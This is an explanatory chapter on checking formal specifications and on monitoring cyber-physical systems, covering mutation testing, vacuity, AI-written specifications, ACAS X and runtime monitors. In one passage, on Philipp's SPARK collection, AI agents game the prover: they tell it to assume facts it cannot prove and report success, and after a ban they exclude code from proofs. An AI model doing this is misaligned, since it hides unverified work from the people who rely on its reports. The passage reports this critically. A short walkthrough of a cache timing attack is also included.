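The simplest test, which can be done before the program is written, is to write down an input and an output and check whether the specification accepts the pair. Goldweber and colleagues do this with small proofs. For the sorting specification, they take the input 42, 1, 500 and the output 42, 500, which has lost a number, and try to prove that the specification rejects the pair. With the version that only requires ascending order, the proof fails. That could just mean the prover needs help, so they try to prove the opposite, that the specification accepts the pair. This proof succeeds, which confirms the fault.

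A good set of examples includes valid and invalid inputs, and correct and incorrect outputs. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why with a program that searches a sorted list for a number. The program should return the first position where the number occurs, counting from 0, or −1 if it is absent.

| Mistake in the specification | Example that exposes it |
|---|---|
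| Requires each item to be larger than the one before | Rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
| Does not require the list to be sorted | Accepts the invalid list 3, 2, 3 |
| Does not allow the answer −1 | Rejects −1 for the number 24, which is not in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
| Does not require the first occurrence | Accepts position 3 for the number 20, which first occurs at position 1 |

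Goldweber and colleagues tested ten deliberately faulty sorting specifications with 21 examples, which together exposed all ten. Two examples exposed nothing because they were too easy. Some faults showed up only in examples with incorrect outputs, and others only in examples with correct ones.

### Expected consequences

An example covers one case, or a small range of them. To cover every case, a tester can write a statement that ought to follow from the specification and try to derive it with the prover. The repaired sorting specification should imply that the output is as long as the input, that its first item is the smallest in the input, and that sorting a sorted list changes nothing. None of these follows from the ascending-only version.

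If the proof fails, the expectation itself may be wrong. In *When Invariants Aren't*, Barry and Kirstein describe a case involving DAI, a cryptocurrency worth about $6.5 billion in May 2022. People who worked on it had known since 2018 of a relationship between certain quantities in the system that was supposed to always hold. They thought it could be proved mathematically, but it was false. It is therefore worth trying to prove a consequence even when everyone believes it.

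### Vacuity

A specification is satisfied vacuously if it holds only because its condition never arises. *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* gives the standard example, "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A system that never receives a request satisfies this, even if it would handle one badly.

A specification also rules out no programs if its precondition can never be true. Suppose two engineers write the precondition for a drug pump. One, thinking in grams, requires the patient's weight to be at least 500, and the other, thinking in kilograms, requires it to be at most 300. No number satisfies both requirements, so every program meets the specification, including one that empties the syringe into the patient.

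There are two ways to check whether a precondition contradicts itself. The first is to have the prover try to derive a falsehood, such as 0 = 1, from it. If the prover succeeds, the precondition is contradictory. If it fails, the precondition may still be contradictory in a way the prover cannot detect. The second way is safer, and is to find an input that satisfies the precondition. For a condition about behaviour, such as the arrival of a request, the tester should find a run of the system in which it occurs.

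Vacuity is common enough to be worth checking for every time. Researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that about 20 per cent of specifications typically passed vacuously when engineers first verified a new hardware design. Every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of its surroundings.

Tests of outputs can miss a faulty precondition. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, deliberately built a specification that accepted every correct output in their tests and rejected every incorrect one, but whose precondition accepted none of the inputs the program was supposed to handle. They did not measure how often this happens by accident, but the example is a good reason to test preconditions separately.

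A vacuous specification helped a serious bug go unnoticed at Notional Finance, a lending service that runs on a blockchain. In January 2022 an outside researcher found that its program could count a customer's spare collateral at twice its value. According to Immunefi's *Notional Double Counting Free Collateral Bugfix Review*, he showed on a private copy of the system that he could drain all 26.2 million DAI from one of its markets. Three audit firms had reviewed the faulty code. Notional Finance's *Critical Bug Payout Report* adds that a formal check meant to catch this vulnerability had been constructed incorrectly. Goldweber and colleagues attribute the check's failure to a vacuous part of the specification.

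### Deliberate mistakes

Fonseca and colleagues exposed the gap in IronFleet's specification by deliberately breaking the program and finding that it still passed verification. Mutation testing does this systematically. A tool makes many small changes to a program, one at a time, and tries to verify each altered version. If a version that produces different results still passes, the specification is too weak. For example, a sorting program changed to always return the empty list would still pass the specification that requires only ascending order.

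Some changes survive without revealing any weakness. For example, a sorting program that makes a fixed number of passes may swap two neighbouring numbers when the left one is larger. Changing "larger" to "larger or equal" makes it swap equal numbers too, which doesn't affect the result. Someone therefore has to check whether each surviving change matters.

*MutDafny* (2025) describes a tool that changes programs in Dafny, a language in which people write code and specifications together and an automatic prover checks one against the other. IronSpec, built by Goldweber and colleagues, also works on Dafny but changes the specification instead, for example by replacing "less than or equal" with "less than". It discards any change that makes the specification weaker or equivalent, because the old proof would still hold, and any change that makes it vacuous. Then it reruns the full proof with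 each remaining version. If the proof succeeds, the program already meets a stricter specification than anyone asked for, and the tester checks whether what the original allows and the stricter one forbids is harmless or unwanted.

Goldweber and colleagues chose this approach because specifications are shorter than programs, and because a prover can often determine which of two specifications is stricter. There is no equally reliable way to compare two programs.

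### Ten faults in six verified systems

IronSpec also has a quick check that needs no prover. It warns the tester if a specification requires a result that does not depend on the input, or leaves part of the output unconstrained. Goldweber and colleagues used this check, concrete examples and mutation to find ten specification faults in six verified systems, and the systems' developers confirmed them.

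| System | Faults | What first pointed to them |
|---|---|---|
| TrueSat, a logic solver | 2 | Quick check |
| Ethereum 2.0, a blockchain | 1 | Quick check |
| Amazon's encryption library | 2 | Quick check |
| QBFT, a protocol for agreeing on new blocks | 3 | Concrete examples |
| Distributed Validator, another Ethereum protocol | 1 | Mutation |
| daisy-nfsd, a file server | 1 | Mutation |

The specification of Amazon's library would have allowed an encryption program that returned a single zero byte for every message. The file server's specification would have allowed a server that always answered certain requests with an error, a gap its developers already knew about. Neither program actually behaved this way, so the danger, as with IronFleet, came from later changes to the program.

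The QBFT protocol has to work even if some of the participating computers are dishonest, so its specification describes what an attacker can do. Goldweber and colleagues found that this description gave the attacker too little power in one respect, because it let the attacker copy other computers' signatures from only some kinds of message. When they removed this restriction, the safety proof failed. The description also gave the attacker too much power, because it let the attacker put honest computers' signatures on a proposed block without having received them. A third fault, in the specification for creating a new block, let even an honest computer send out a block that already carried a full set of signatures. The original proof had succeeded because these faults cancelled out. In both Ethereum protocols, mutation revealed no faults in the safety property itself. The weak points were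 in the domain assumptions, which describe the system's surroundings and which reviewers may read less carefully than the safety property.

The method required modest effort compared with a proof. The file server's fault took one to two hours to find and confirm. Writing examples for the largest systems took up to several days, and mutation took about three hours of computing on 21 servers. The researchers judged 13 of the 61 surviving changes in all their tests to be false alarms.

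### When only one answer is allowed

A mutation tool may find nothing because it tried the wrong changes. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) instead provides evidence that anyone can recheck. In the paper's terms, a specification is strong if it accepts exactly one output for every allowed input, and weak if it accepts more than one for some allowed input.

To show that a specification is weak, their tool searches for a second program that also passes verification and an input on which the two programs give different results. It generates the second program by mutation and tries up to about 200 allowed inputs. One benchmark problem is to find the smallest number of rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification requires only that the result be at least zero. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns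 462, but a program that always returns 0 also passes verification.

To show that a specification is strong, the tool generates a short piece of code that runs the program twice on the same input, then uses Dafny to try to prove that the results are equal. Dafny can use only the specification, not the program's code, so the proof can succeed only if the specification allows at most one result for each input. The tool also tries to derive a falsehood from the assumptions, to catch vacuous specifications.

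The researchers applied this to 3,910 programs from two collections of programming exercises. They certified 587 specifications as strong and 3,323 as weak, 91 per cent of them automatically. In one collection, people had labelled the specifications by hand. The certificates contradicted 20 of their 218 labels, and 19 of those 20 had marked a weak specification as strong. In the other collection, an AI model had written the specifications. Where a file contained a single program, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong, or 70 per cent, were weak.

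Those proportions come from exercises and are weak evidence about industrial software, but they show that reading a specification is an unreliable way to judge it. Lahiri gives another example of a specification that expert reviewers had labelled strong, this time for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every item in the result to be in both lists, without repeats, but did not require every shared item to be in the result. The empty list therefore satisfies it, just as it satisfies the sorting specification.

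The results also show why a mutation score, the share of altered programs that fail verification, is a poor substitute for a certificate. Among the 324 specifications for which the tool had a score but no certificate, 21 weak ones scored 100 per cent and 61 of the 72 strong ones scored below that. Silva and colleagues classified these cases separately.

A weak specification is not always wrong. A route planner may be free to choose between two equally short routes, and a specification that forced one of them would be needlessly strict. A certificate of weakness gives the engineer two programs and an input on which they differ, and the engineer has to decide whether both are acceptable.

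### Specifications written by AI

AI models now write many specifications as well as the programs and proofs, so the person who wants the software may never have read what was proved about it. Several studies from 2026 measured how good these specifications are.

Agarwal and colleagues asked six models to write formal specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. They tested the specifications on the site's official cases and on inputs that competitors had written to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a specification that passed every test for 77.8 per cent of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8 per cent and Opus 4.6 for 51.1 per cent. The other three models, which have openly available weights, succeeded on between 21.5 and 25.5 per cent, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. All six models have since been superseded,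 so the types of error will stay relevant longer than the scores.

Three types of error were common. Some specifications left out a fact about the input that a correct program needs, some accepted incorrect outputs, and some rejected correct ones. Testing only with examples of correct behaviour would have missed many of these errors. GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate was 76.6 per cent on cases a specification should accept, but fell to 57.8 per cent when Agarwal and colleagues added cases a specification should reject.

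GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve problems that it had specified incorrectly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which the model had written a faulty specification and each input had a single correct answer. It wrote a working Python program for 153 of them. When asked to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that had failed a test, so asking a model whether its specification is right is no substitute for running examples.

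Real software is harder to specify than a competition problem. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write specifications for 500 reported problems in existing software. On average, about 56 per cent passed an audit by other AI models, which also ran trial programs through the verifier. The auditors may have wrongly passed some specifications and wrongly rejected others. Specifications usually failed because the model specified some functions accurately but left out others that the repair also had to change.

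The model fixed about 85 per cent of the problems whether or not it wrote its own specification. When Ma and colleagues supplied a correct specification instead, it fixed 95 per cent. Part of that gain came from the specification showing the model where in the code to look, but most of it remained when the researchers accounted for this.

Sometimes there is hardly any specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a language designed for verification. The prover accepted all 49,280 statements it had to check. The collection included FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist quantum computers. The program packed two bits of the message into each number for every size of FrodoKEM, which is correct only for the smallest size. Neither the proof nor the official test cases for the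 smallest size revealed the fault, which was found only with the test cases for the larger sizes.

Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification, but the agents had proved only that the FrodoKEM program would not suffer run-time errors, such as reading outside its memory. Nobody had proved that it computed FrodoKEM. The proofs for another program in the collection, which handled SSH, a standard for secure connections, also covered only run-time errors. That program combined two inputs to its encryption keys in the wrong order. Every proof succeeded and the connection appeared to open normally, but the first encrypted message failed when the program talked to OpenSSH, a widely used, independently written SSH program.

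The agents also tried to get round the prover. One told it to assume facts it could not prove, and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agents excluded code from the proof in many places instead.

### Asking the user

Lahiri argues that the main task is now "intent formalization", which means turning an informal request into statements that a computer can check. The request "remove duplicates" is ambiguous. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user may want 1, 2, 3, 4 and another may want 1, 3, 4, with both 2s removed. A formal statement would specify which result is wanted, but many users could not read one.

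TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, asks users about examples instead. It has an AI model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs that make them produce different outputs, and asks the user whether one of those outputs is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the idea is sound because most people find it easier to judge an example than a formula.

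This method only finds problems where the candidates disagree. If they all leave out the same requirement, the method won't produce a question about it. Omission was the most common failure that Ma and colleagues found, so someone still has to check the request for missing requirements.

### A precise specification of a harmful action

All these checks compare a specification with what somebody meant. They find specifications that allow too much or rule out good programs, but they cannot tell whether the intention was safe. The rule in the batch reactor accident was to respond to any fault by leaving every control as it was and sounding the alarm. It would have passed every check:

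- **Concrete example:** the gearbox is low on oil and the water valve is slightly open, so the valve stays slightly open and the alarm sounds. The programmers would have agreed that this was right.
- **Expected consequence:** no valve moves after a fault. This follows from the rule.
- **Vacuity:** faults do occur, so the condition arises.
- **Mutation:** a program altered to open the water valve fully after a fault fails the proof.
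- **Strength:** the rule allows exactly one response in every state, so a tool like DafnyCert would certify it as strong.

Silva and colleagues acknowledge this limit. One specification they certified as strong allowed only one answer for each input, but not the one the exercise required. A reviewer could spot that mistake by reading the exercise. At the reactor, the programmers' instructions would have matched the rule, so reading them would not have revealed a mistake.

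The rule fails when someone checks it against a safety constraint from the hazard analysis. For the reactor, the constraint was that enough cooling water must flow whenever catalyst can still react. A prover could not derive this from the rule and the domain assumptions. A suitable tool could also produce the accident as a counterexample, in which the catalyst has just gone in, the water has only begun to flow, and a fault is reported.

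This calculation is just another proof of an expected consequence, but the source of the constraint makes it more useful. The reactor's programmers believed that freezing the controls was safe, and any consequences they wrote down would probably have reflected that belief. Other people should therefore derive the constraints, starting from the losses, preferably before reading the specification.

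Even an elaborate check can miss an error that it shares with the system being checked. Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, audited the card payment software of his own restaurant, much of it by running the software against a program that imitated the payment company's service. The software and the imitation both misread how the company's replies were laid out, so the audit could not detect the error. A single trial on the company's real test service revealed it. The error would have prevented the software from ever running a procedure for recovering from failed payments. Claude models had both written the software and carried out the audit. Using a different model or person for the check gives some protection, but it is better to base the check on a different source, as Philipp's tests did when they used the official FrodoKEM cases and OpenSSH.

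## Modelling the physical world and noticing when the model is wrong

Safety constraints on cars, reactors and aircraft concern things that move, heat up or flow. To prove that a program maintains such a constraint, engineers have to include the physics in the domain assumptions, W. They also need a way to tell when the real world stops behaving as W describes.

### Putting motion into a proof

A program changes its variables in steps, but a car's position changes continuously. A hybrid model represents both kinds of change. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes a small programming language for writing such models. Besides the usual assignments, tests, choices and loops, the language has differential equations, which give the rates at which quantities change. For example, x′ = v, v′ = −b means that position x changes at the rate v while speed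 v falls at the rate b. The equations can run for any length of time while a stated condition holds, such as that the speed is not negative.

The model can leave choices open. If it allows the controller either to brake or to accelerate, a proof about the model covers every controller that does one or the other, whatever rule it uses to choose. Open choices can also represent things the designers cannot know, such as when the car in front will slow down.

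A typical theorem has this form:

P → [α]Q

It means that if P is true at the start, Q is true after every possible run of the model α. Because a run may end at any moment, Q must hold throughout. P and Q are the precondition and postcondition from the drug pump example, but α now includes physical motion as well as a program.

Platzer's group built a theorem prover for these models, KeYmaera X, and has applied it to ground robots, railways and aircraft. Fewer than 2,000 lines of its code are critical to the soundness of a proof. However, it passes arithmetic questions to Mathematica or Z3, which usually must be trusted too.

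### A car that brakes in time

Suppose a car at position x is travelling at speed v towards an obstacle at position m, and its brakes slow it at the rate b. Its stopping distance is v²/2b. The controller may accelerate only while the gap, m − x, is larger than that, and must otherwise brake. The theorem to prove is that if the car starts with enough room to stop, it never passes m:

v ≥ 0 and b > 0 and x + v²/2b ≤ m → [car] x ≤ m

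The quantity x + v²/2b is the point where the car would come to rest if it braked now. While the car brakes, x grows at the rate v and v²/2b shrinks at the same rate, so the stopping point doesn't move. While the car accelerates, the stopping point moves forward, but the controller must brake as soon as the stopping point reaches m. The stopping point therefore never passes m, and since the car is never beyond its stopping point, the car never passes m either.

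This proof assumes that the controller reacts at exactly the right instant. A real controller checks the gap at intervals, and in the meantime the car may be accelerating. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, give the rule for a controller that runs at least once every T seconds in a car that accelerates at the rate A. It may accelerate only if the gap is larger than

v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + vT)

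The added term covers the distance the car travels before the next check and the extra braking distance it needs because it has gained speed. At 20 m/s, with b = 8 m/s² and A = 2 m/s², the stopping distance alone is 25 m. Checking every tenth of a second raises the required gap to 27.5 m, and every half second to 37.8 m. The calculations below ignore this delay to keep the numbers simple.

### The same car on ice

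On a dry road, the controller brakes 25 m from the obstacle and the car stops just in time. On ice, the braking deceleration b might be only 2 m/s², and the stopping distance is then 100 m. If the controller still uses 8 m/s², it brakes at 25 m and the car hits the obstacle at about 17 m/s.

The proof is still valid, and it holds for every positive b, including the value on ice. But b appears in both the controller's rule and the equation for the brakes, and the theorem assumes that the two values are the same. In the real car, an engineer chose the value in the rule, and it may not match the b of the brakes, which depends on the weather.

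The engineers could set the controller's b to 2 and assume only that the brakes slow the car at 2 m/s² or more. That is true on both roads, and the proof still works with small changes. But the car would then need a gap of 100 m at 20 m/s even on a dry road, and other drivers would keep moving into it. The assumption could still fail, because wet ice can be even more slippery.

Platzer makes a similar point about a proved model of a bouncing ball. If someone renames the file "car" and reruns the proof, it will still succeed, but no actual car will be safer.

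### Safe regions for aircraft

The American aviation regulator, the FAA, began developing the collision-avoidance system ACAS X to replace TCAS. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) reports an FAA-sponsored analysis of a development version called run 13.

ACAS X advises a pilot to change or maintain vertical speed, for example "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" or "do not climb". It can give any one of 16 such advisories, or none. Its main purpose is to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The other aircraft, called the intruder, must therefore stay outside an imaginary puck, 1,000 feet across and 200 feet thick, centred on the pilot's aircraft.

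ACAS X advisories come from a huge table of scores. An optimisation program calculated the table in advance, weighing the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. Proving the table correct entry by entry was not feasible. Nor could anyone prove that ACAS X always prevents collisions, because two aircraft may already be too close to avoid each other. Jeannin and colleagues therefore worked out the conditions under which each advisory is safe, proved those conditions correct, and compared them with the table.

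An advisory's safe region is the set of situations in which the advisory is safe. Suppose a descending pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. In the slowest response that complies, the aircraft curves upwards at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity until it reaches that rate, then climbs in a straight line. Every other response that complies keeps the aircraft on or above this path. If the intruder is below or to the side of every puck centred on the path, the situation is in the safe region.

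The hybrid model for the proof is a loop. ACAS X either keeps its current advisory or issues a new one that is safe in the present situation. The pilot chooses any acceleration that complies, and both aircraft fly on. Prebet and Platzer give the theorem in a short form, which in plainer words is:

(initial conditions and safe region) → [((new advisory; ?safe region ∪ keep advisory); accelerate; fly)*] no collision

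The question mark is a test that discards any run in which the new advisory is not safe. The symbol ∪ marks a choice, and the star repeats the loop any number of times. KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, checked the proof.

Jeannin and colleagues described each safe region with two formulas. The first refers to every future moment of the flight, which makes it convenient for the proof. The second uses only arithmetic on the present positions and speeds, so a computer can evaluate it quickly. They proved the two equivalent and used the second for the comparison.

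### Comparing the regions with the advice table

The table covers a grid of situations that differ in the distance between the aircraft, their speeds and the previous advisory. Jeannin and colleagues checked every point on the grid, but left out one recently added advisory for encounters with several aircraft. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advisory was not provably safe but another available advisory was.

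| | Pilot responds after 3 seconds | Pilot responds at once |
|---|---|---|
| Points examined | 648.6 billion | 648.6 billion |
| Safe, or no provably safe alternative | 633.4 billion (97.7%) | 633.0 billion (97.6%) |
| Counterexamples | 15.2 billion (2.3%) | 15.6 billion (2.4%) |

It would be wrong to read this as "97.7 per cent safe", because that figure includes situations in which no advisory was provably safe.

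Some counterexamples were advisories that created a danger. In one, the pilot's aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The intruder was 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher, and was descending at the same rate. On those paths, the pilot's aircraft would have passed about 1,000 feet above the intruder about 22 seconds later. But the table's advisory was "do not climb", and a pilot who levelled off at once would have passed within 67 feet of the intruder. The main cause was the table's inaccurate estimate of the time until the aircraft met, which the developers began improving.

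In another case, the same advisory was dangerous because the pilot might climb more steeply during the three seconds before responding, and levelling off after that would lead to a near collision.

In other counterexamples, the table gave no advisory when it should have. In one, an intruder was descending from 1,000 feet above and was only 150 feet away horizontally. An immediate advisory to descend would have kept the aircraft apart. Without it, the pilot might climb for a second, and an advisory to descend would then come too late. In another, the aircraft were closing so fast that they would meet in about seven seconds, which left no time to wait for the next advisory.

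The analysis assumed that the pilot would follow one advisory forever, but ACAS X can issue a new one every second, so many counterexamples were less serious than these. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, extended the proof to cover advisories that are safe only if a suitable second one follows. They then repeated the comparison for 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration, which took about eight days on 480 processor cores. The number of counterexamples fell from roughly 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million.

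In one remaining case, both aircraft were descending, 300 feet apart in height, and the table's advisory was to maintain the descent. The pilot was already descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and the strongest later advisory to descend was 2,500 feet per minute, too small a change to avoid the intruder. An advisory to climb would have worked if ACAS X had given it at the start.

Jeannin and colleagues describe the comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification. An aircraft is rarely exactly at a grid point, so ACAS X combines the scores from the surrounding points. The resulting advisory may not be the best choice at any of those points. The proof about safe regions covers the spaces between grid points, but the comparison with the table does not.

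The developers used the counterexamples to create simulation tests and improve the design. They had already found at least one of the flaws by simulation, but the proof turned a question about endless possible flights into a quick calculation, which made it possible to check every point on the grid.

### What the aircraft proof assumed

The 2015 proof and comparison relied on these assumptions:

- ACAS X knows the exact positions and speeds of both aircraft.
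- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, without changing its rate of climb or descent.
- The pilot's own aircraft does not turn or change its horizontal speed.
- The pilot starts to comply within a stated delay, accelerates vertically at a quarter of gravity or more (a third for a strengthened advisory), and keeps complying until a new advisory comes.
- Before complying, the pilot accelerates vertically at no more than a third of gravity.
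- There is only one intruder, and it has no collision-avoidance system of its own.

The comparison also left out adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example when the ground is near.

Jeannin and colleagues defend the straight-line assumption by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time. But the assumption is more likely to fail in an emergency, when the other pilot may also be trying to get out of the way, as at Überlingen, where both aircraft descended.

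*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) relaxed this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots. The intruder may change its vertical speed and, in some models, its horizontal direction. Its pilot may do the wrong thing out of confusion but is not trying to cause a collision. The other pilot has to choose an acceleration without knowing what the intruder will do next.

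The new theorem states that, from a safe starting position, the pilot always has some manoeuvre that avoids a collision. This is weaker in one respect than the earlier theorem, which covered every manoeuvre that complied with the advisory. The new theorem also still assumes limits on the intruder, including a maximum vertical acceleration. Cleaveland and colleagues explain that these limits are necessary because no strategy can guarantee an escape from a strictly more manoeuvrable aircraft. They consider it reasonable to infer the vertical limit from the intruder's type, but that would be difficult for an unidentified drone.

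### Checking the model during operation

However good a model is, the real system will sometimes depart from it. A runtime monitor is a program that checks during operation whether the assumptions of a proof still hold. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe a method that derives the conditions to check from the model itself and proves that they are the right ones. It produces three kinds of monitor, which would do the following in the car:

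- **Controller monitor:** checks each command before the car carries it out. If the controller orders the car to accelerate when the gap is too small, the monitor replaces the command with braking.
- **Model monitor:** compares the latest measurements with what the model predicts from the previous ones. After a tenth of a second of full braking, a speed of 20 m/s should have fallen to 19.2 m/s. On ice it will still be 19.8 m/s.
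- **Prediction monitor:** checks whether the current command could lead to danger before the next check, even if the brakes differ from the model by up to a stated amount.

With a controller monitor, a system can use a controller that is too complicated to verify, such as a neural network, as long as every command the controller gives passes the monitor's check.

The monitors need some tolerance, because real measurements never match a model exactly. Mitsch and Platzer use a water tank that must not overflow as their main example. One version of the tank model allows for errors in the level sensor, disturbances in the flow and a clock that runs slow. The larger these errors can be, the less water the controller may let in at a time.

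A monitor that is too strict raises false alarms. In Platzer's bouncing-ball model, the ball loses no speed when it bounces, and the theorem is that it never rises above its starting height. A real ball does lose speed, so a monitor based on this model would raise an alarm by the first bounce, even though the lost speed makes the ball less likely to rise too high. An alarm means that the proof no longer applies, which is not always a sign of danger.

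The monitor's code can also differ from its mathematics. ModelPlex's conditions use exact real numbers, which a processor cannot store. Platzer describes another tool, VeriPhy, that turns these conditions into machine code through a chain of proofs, so that rounding does not introduce the kind of error seen in the drug pump.

### Acting while a safe action remains

The simplest monitor would check the requirement itself, such as whether the tank has overflowed or the car has passed the point m. Mitsch and Platzer reject this because the check fails only after the harm has happened.

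The car's model monitor has a similar problem on ice. The controller starts braking 25 m from the obstacle, and a tenth of a second later the monitor correctly detects that the car is slowing too little. By then the car needs another 98 m to stop and has only 23 m, so the monitor has nothing safe to switch to.

*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that a fallback is sure to work only if the system can still discard or undo the action that caused the alarm. A controller monitor can discard a command to accelerate before it reaches the engine, but nothing can restore the 75 m the car has already used up.

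For the alarm to be useful, the car must discover the ice while it still has 100 m to stop. It could test its brakes early by braking fully for a fifth of a second when it is 120 m from the obstacle. Its speed would fall to 18.4 m/s on a dry road but only to 19.6 m/s on ice. About 116 m would then remain, and the car would need 96 m to stop on ice. The car must brake hard in this test because ice may provide enough grip for gentle braking, in which case the measurements would match the model.

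Even a hard test measures only the road under the tyres at that moment. If the ice starts 25 m before the obstacle, the car in the braking example will pass its test at 120 m and still crash. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) considers a car that passes from dry asphalt onto a slippery patch. The proposed monitor may call for a fallback while it is unclear which conditions apply, but the paper presents this as a hypothesis rather than a guarantee.

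A prediction monitor could cover this case if the designers allowed b to be anywhere between 2 and 8. It would then require a gap of 100 m at all times, just as the cautious controller did. Mitsch and Platzer say that some such limit is unavoidable, because no monitor can guarantee safety if there is no limit on how far the real system can differ from the model. Engineers who use a monitor therefore still need domain assumptions, but the monitor can let them rely on a weaker one, such as "b is at least 2" instead of "b is 8".

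Extra information can make caution less restrictive. If a thermometer shows that the road might be icy, the car can slow to 10 m/s, a speed from which it can stop within 25 m even when b is 2. On warm days it can keep to the shorter gap.

### Handing control to something simpler

The Simplex design builds the fallback into the system from the start. As *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes it, an unverified, high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a simple, verifiable controller serves as a backup. When the system gets close to an unsafe state, a decision module switches control to the backup.

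The decision module must switch to the backup before the system leaves the recoverable region, which is the set of states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that the switching can only be as good as the designers' description of this region. The backup will take over needlessly if they draw the region too small, and may take over too late to help if they draw it too large.

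In the car, the backup could be a program that only brakes. The recoverable region is then every state in which the gap is at least v²/2b. At 20 m/s with a gap of 60 m, the car is inside the region on a dry road but outside it on ice. On ice, a decision module that uses b = 8 will leave the high-performance controller in charge for another 35 m, when it should already have switched to the backup.

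Damage to the machine can have the same effect as ice. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system moves, so a Simplex design made for the undamaged system may no longer work. For this reason, a ModelPlex monitor checks the physics as well as the controller's commands.

Jeannin and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for ACAS X. A monitor would check the final advisory against the safe regions and replace it with a safe one if necessary. This would keep the optimised table for ordinary use and give a strong guarantee whenever the assumptions about pilots and intruders held. But when no advisory is provably safe, the monitor would have no better advisory to substitute.

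A backup also has to be independent of whatever might go wrong. *Certifiable State Integrity* lists resources the two controllers may share, including sensors, power, processors and memory. Switching controllers doesn't help if both get the gap from the same faulty radar or use the same corrupted memory.

### What monitors miss

A monitor compares measurements with a model, so it cannot check a quantity that nobody measures. The car's monitor checks speed and distance. On a long descent, the car's brakes may overheat and lose much of their stopping power, but if the car has no brake temperature sensor, the measurements will match the model until the car next brakes hard.

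Measurements can also be wrong in a way that fits the model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that not every verified property can be monitored directly, and that a monitor is only as reliable as the process that turns physical events into the data it checks. The Cruise car had lost track of the woman underneath it, so a monitor that relied on the same tracking data would probably have let the car pull over.

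Effects that nobody modelled are even harder to notice, because there may be no prediction to compare with a measurement. Timing leaks in verified operating-system kernels are a good example, since the model used in seL4's confidentiality proof does not include timing channels.

The leak comes from the cache, a small, fast memory where a processor keeps copies of recently used data. Reading from the cache takes around a billionth of a second, while reading from main memory can take nearly a hundred times as long. Two programs that take turns on the same processor may share a cache, even though neither can read the other's memory.

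Suppose one program holds a secret number from 0 to 7 and uses it to look up an entry in a table. Each of the eight entries goes into a different part of the cache. A spying program can find the number like this:

1. It fills all eight parts of the cache with its own data.
2. It waits while the other program runs. If the secret is 5, the processor loads entry 5 and pushes the spy's data out of that part of the cache.
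3. It reads its own data back and times each read. The read from part 5 is slow, so the secret is 5.

The spy has read only its own memory, and the kernel has enforced every rule in its specification. The proof's model leaves out how long a read takes, just as the model at Thule left out the moon. Fast and slow reads return the same value, so a monitor derived from the proof's model would find nothing wrong at any step.

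Once engineers know about the leak, they can reduce it. The kernel can give each program its own part of the cache, or empty the cache whenever it switches between programs, though both measures slow the computer down. Proving that they work would require a model of everything in the processor that affects timing, but manufacturers do not publish all of those details.

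## Protecting against corrupted memory and damaged parts

A proof about a program assumes that a variable keeps its value until the program changes it. In the drug pump, the third line lowers dose to limit if dose is too high. No later line changes dose, so according to the proof, it is still within the limit when the pump reads it. Suppose the limit is 50 and the dose is 40, stored in 16 bits as 0000000000101000. One flipped bit can turn this into 0000001000101000, which is 552. The proof doesn't allow for this value because no line of the program could have produced it.

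A second check of the dose, just before the pump reads it, would leave less time for a bit flip to do harm. But the flip could still come after the second check, or change the limit instead of the dose.

### Transient faults and permanent damage

A transient fault changes stored data or a calculation without breaking the hardware, so the program can repair corrupted memory by writing the correct value back. One example is a single-event upset, in which one energetic particle changes a stored bit. Permanent damage, such as a bit stuck at 0, remains after every correction. Some damaged parts fail only when they are hot or when they handle certain numbers. Repeating a calculation usually corrects an error caused by a transient fault, but a damaged processor may give the same wrong answer again.

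University of Surrey's *World-first UK space weather probes capture biggest solar radiation spike* (2025) estimates that aircraft memory at cruising altitude could have suffered about 60 upsets per hour per gigabyte at the peak of a solar storm on 11 November 2025. Radiation was then almost ten times its normal level, so if upsets rise in proportion, the ordinary rate would be about six. At that rate, a flight computer with one megabyte of memory would have an upset roughly every 170 hours in the air, and a fleet of several thousand aircraft would have hundreds a day.

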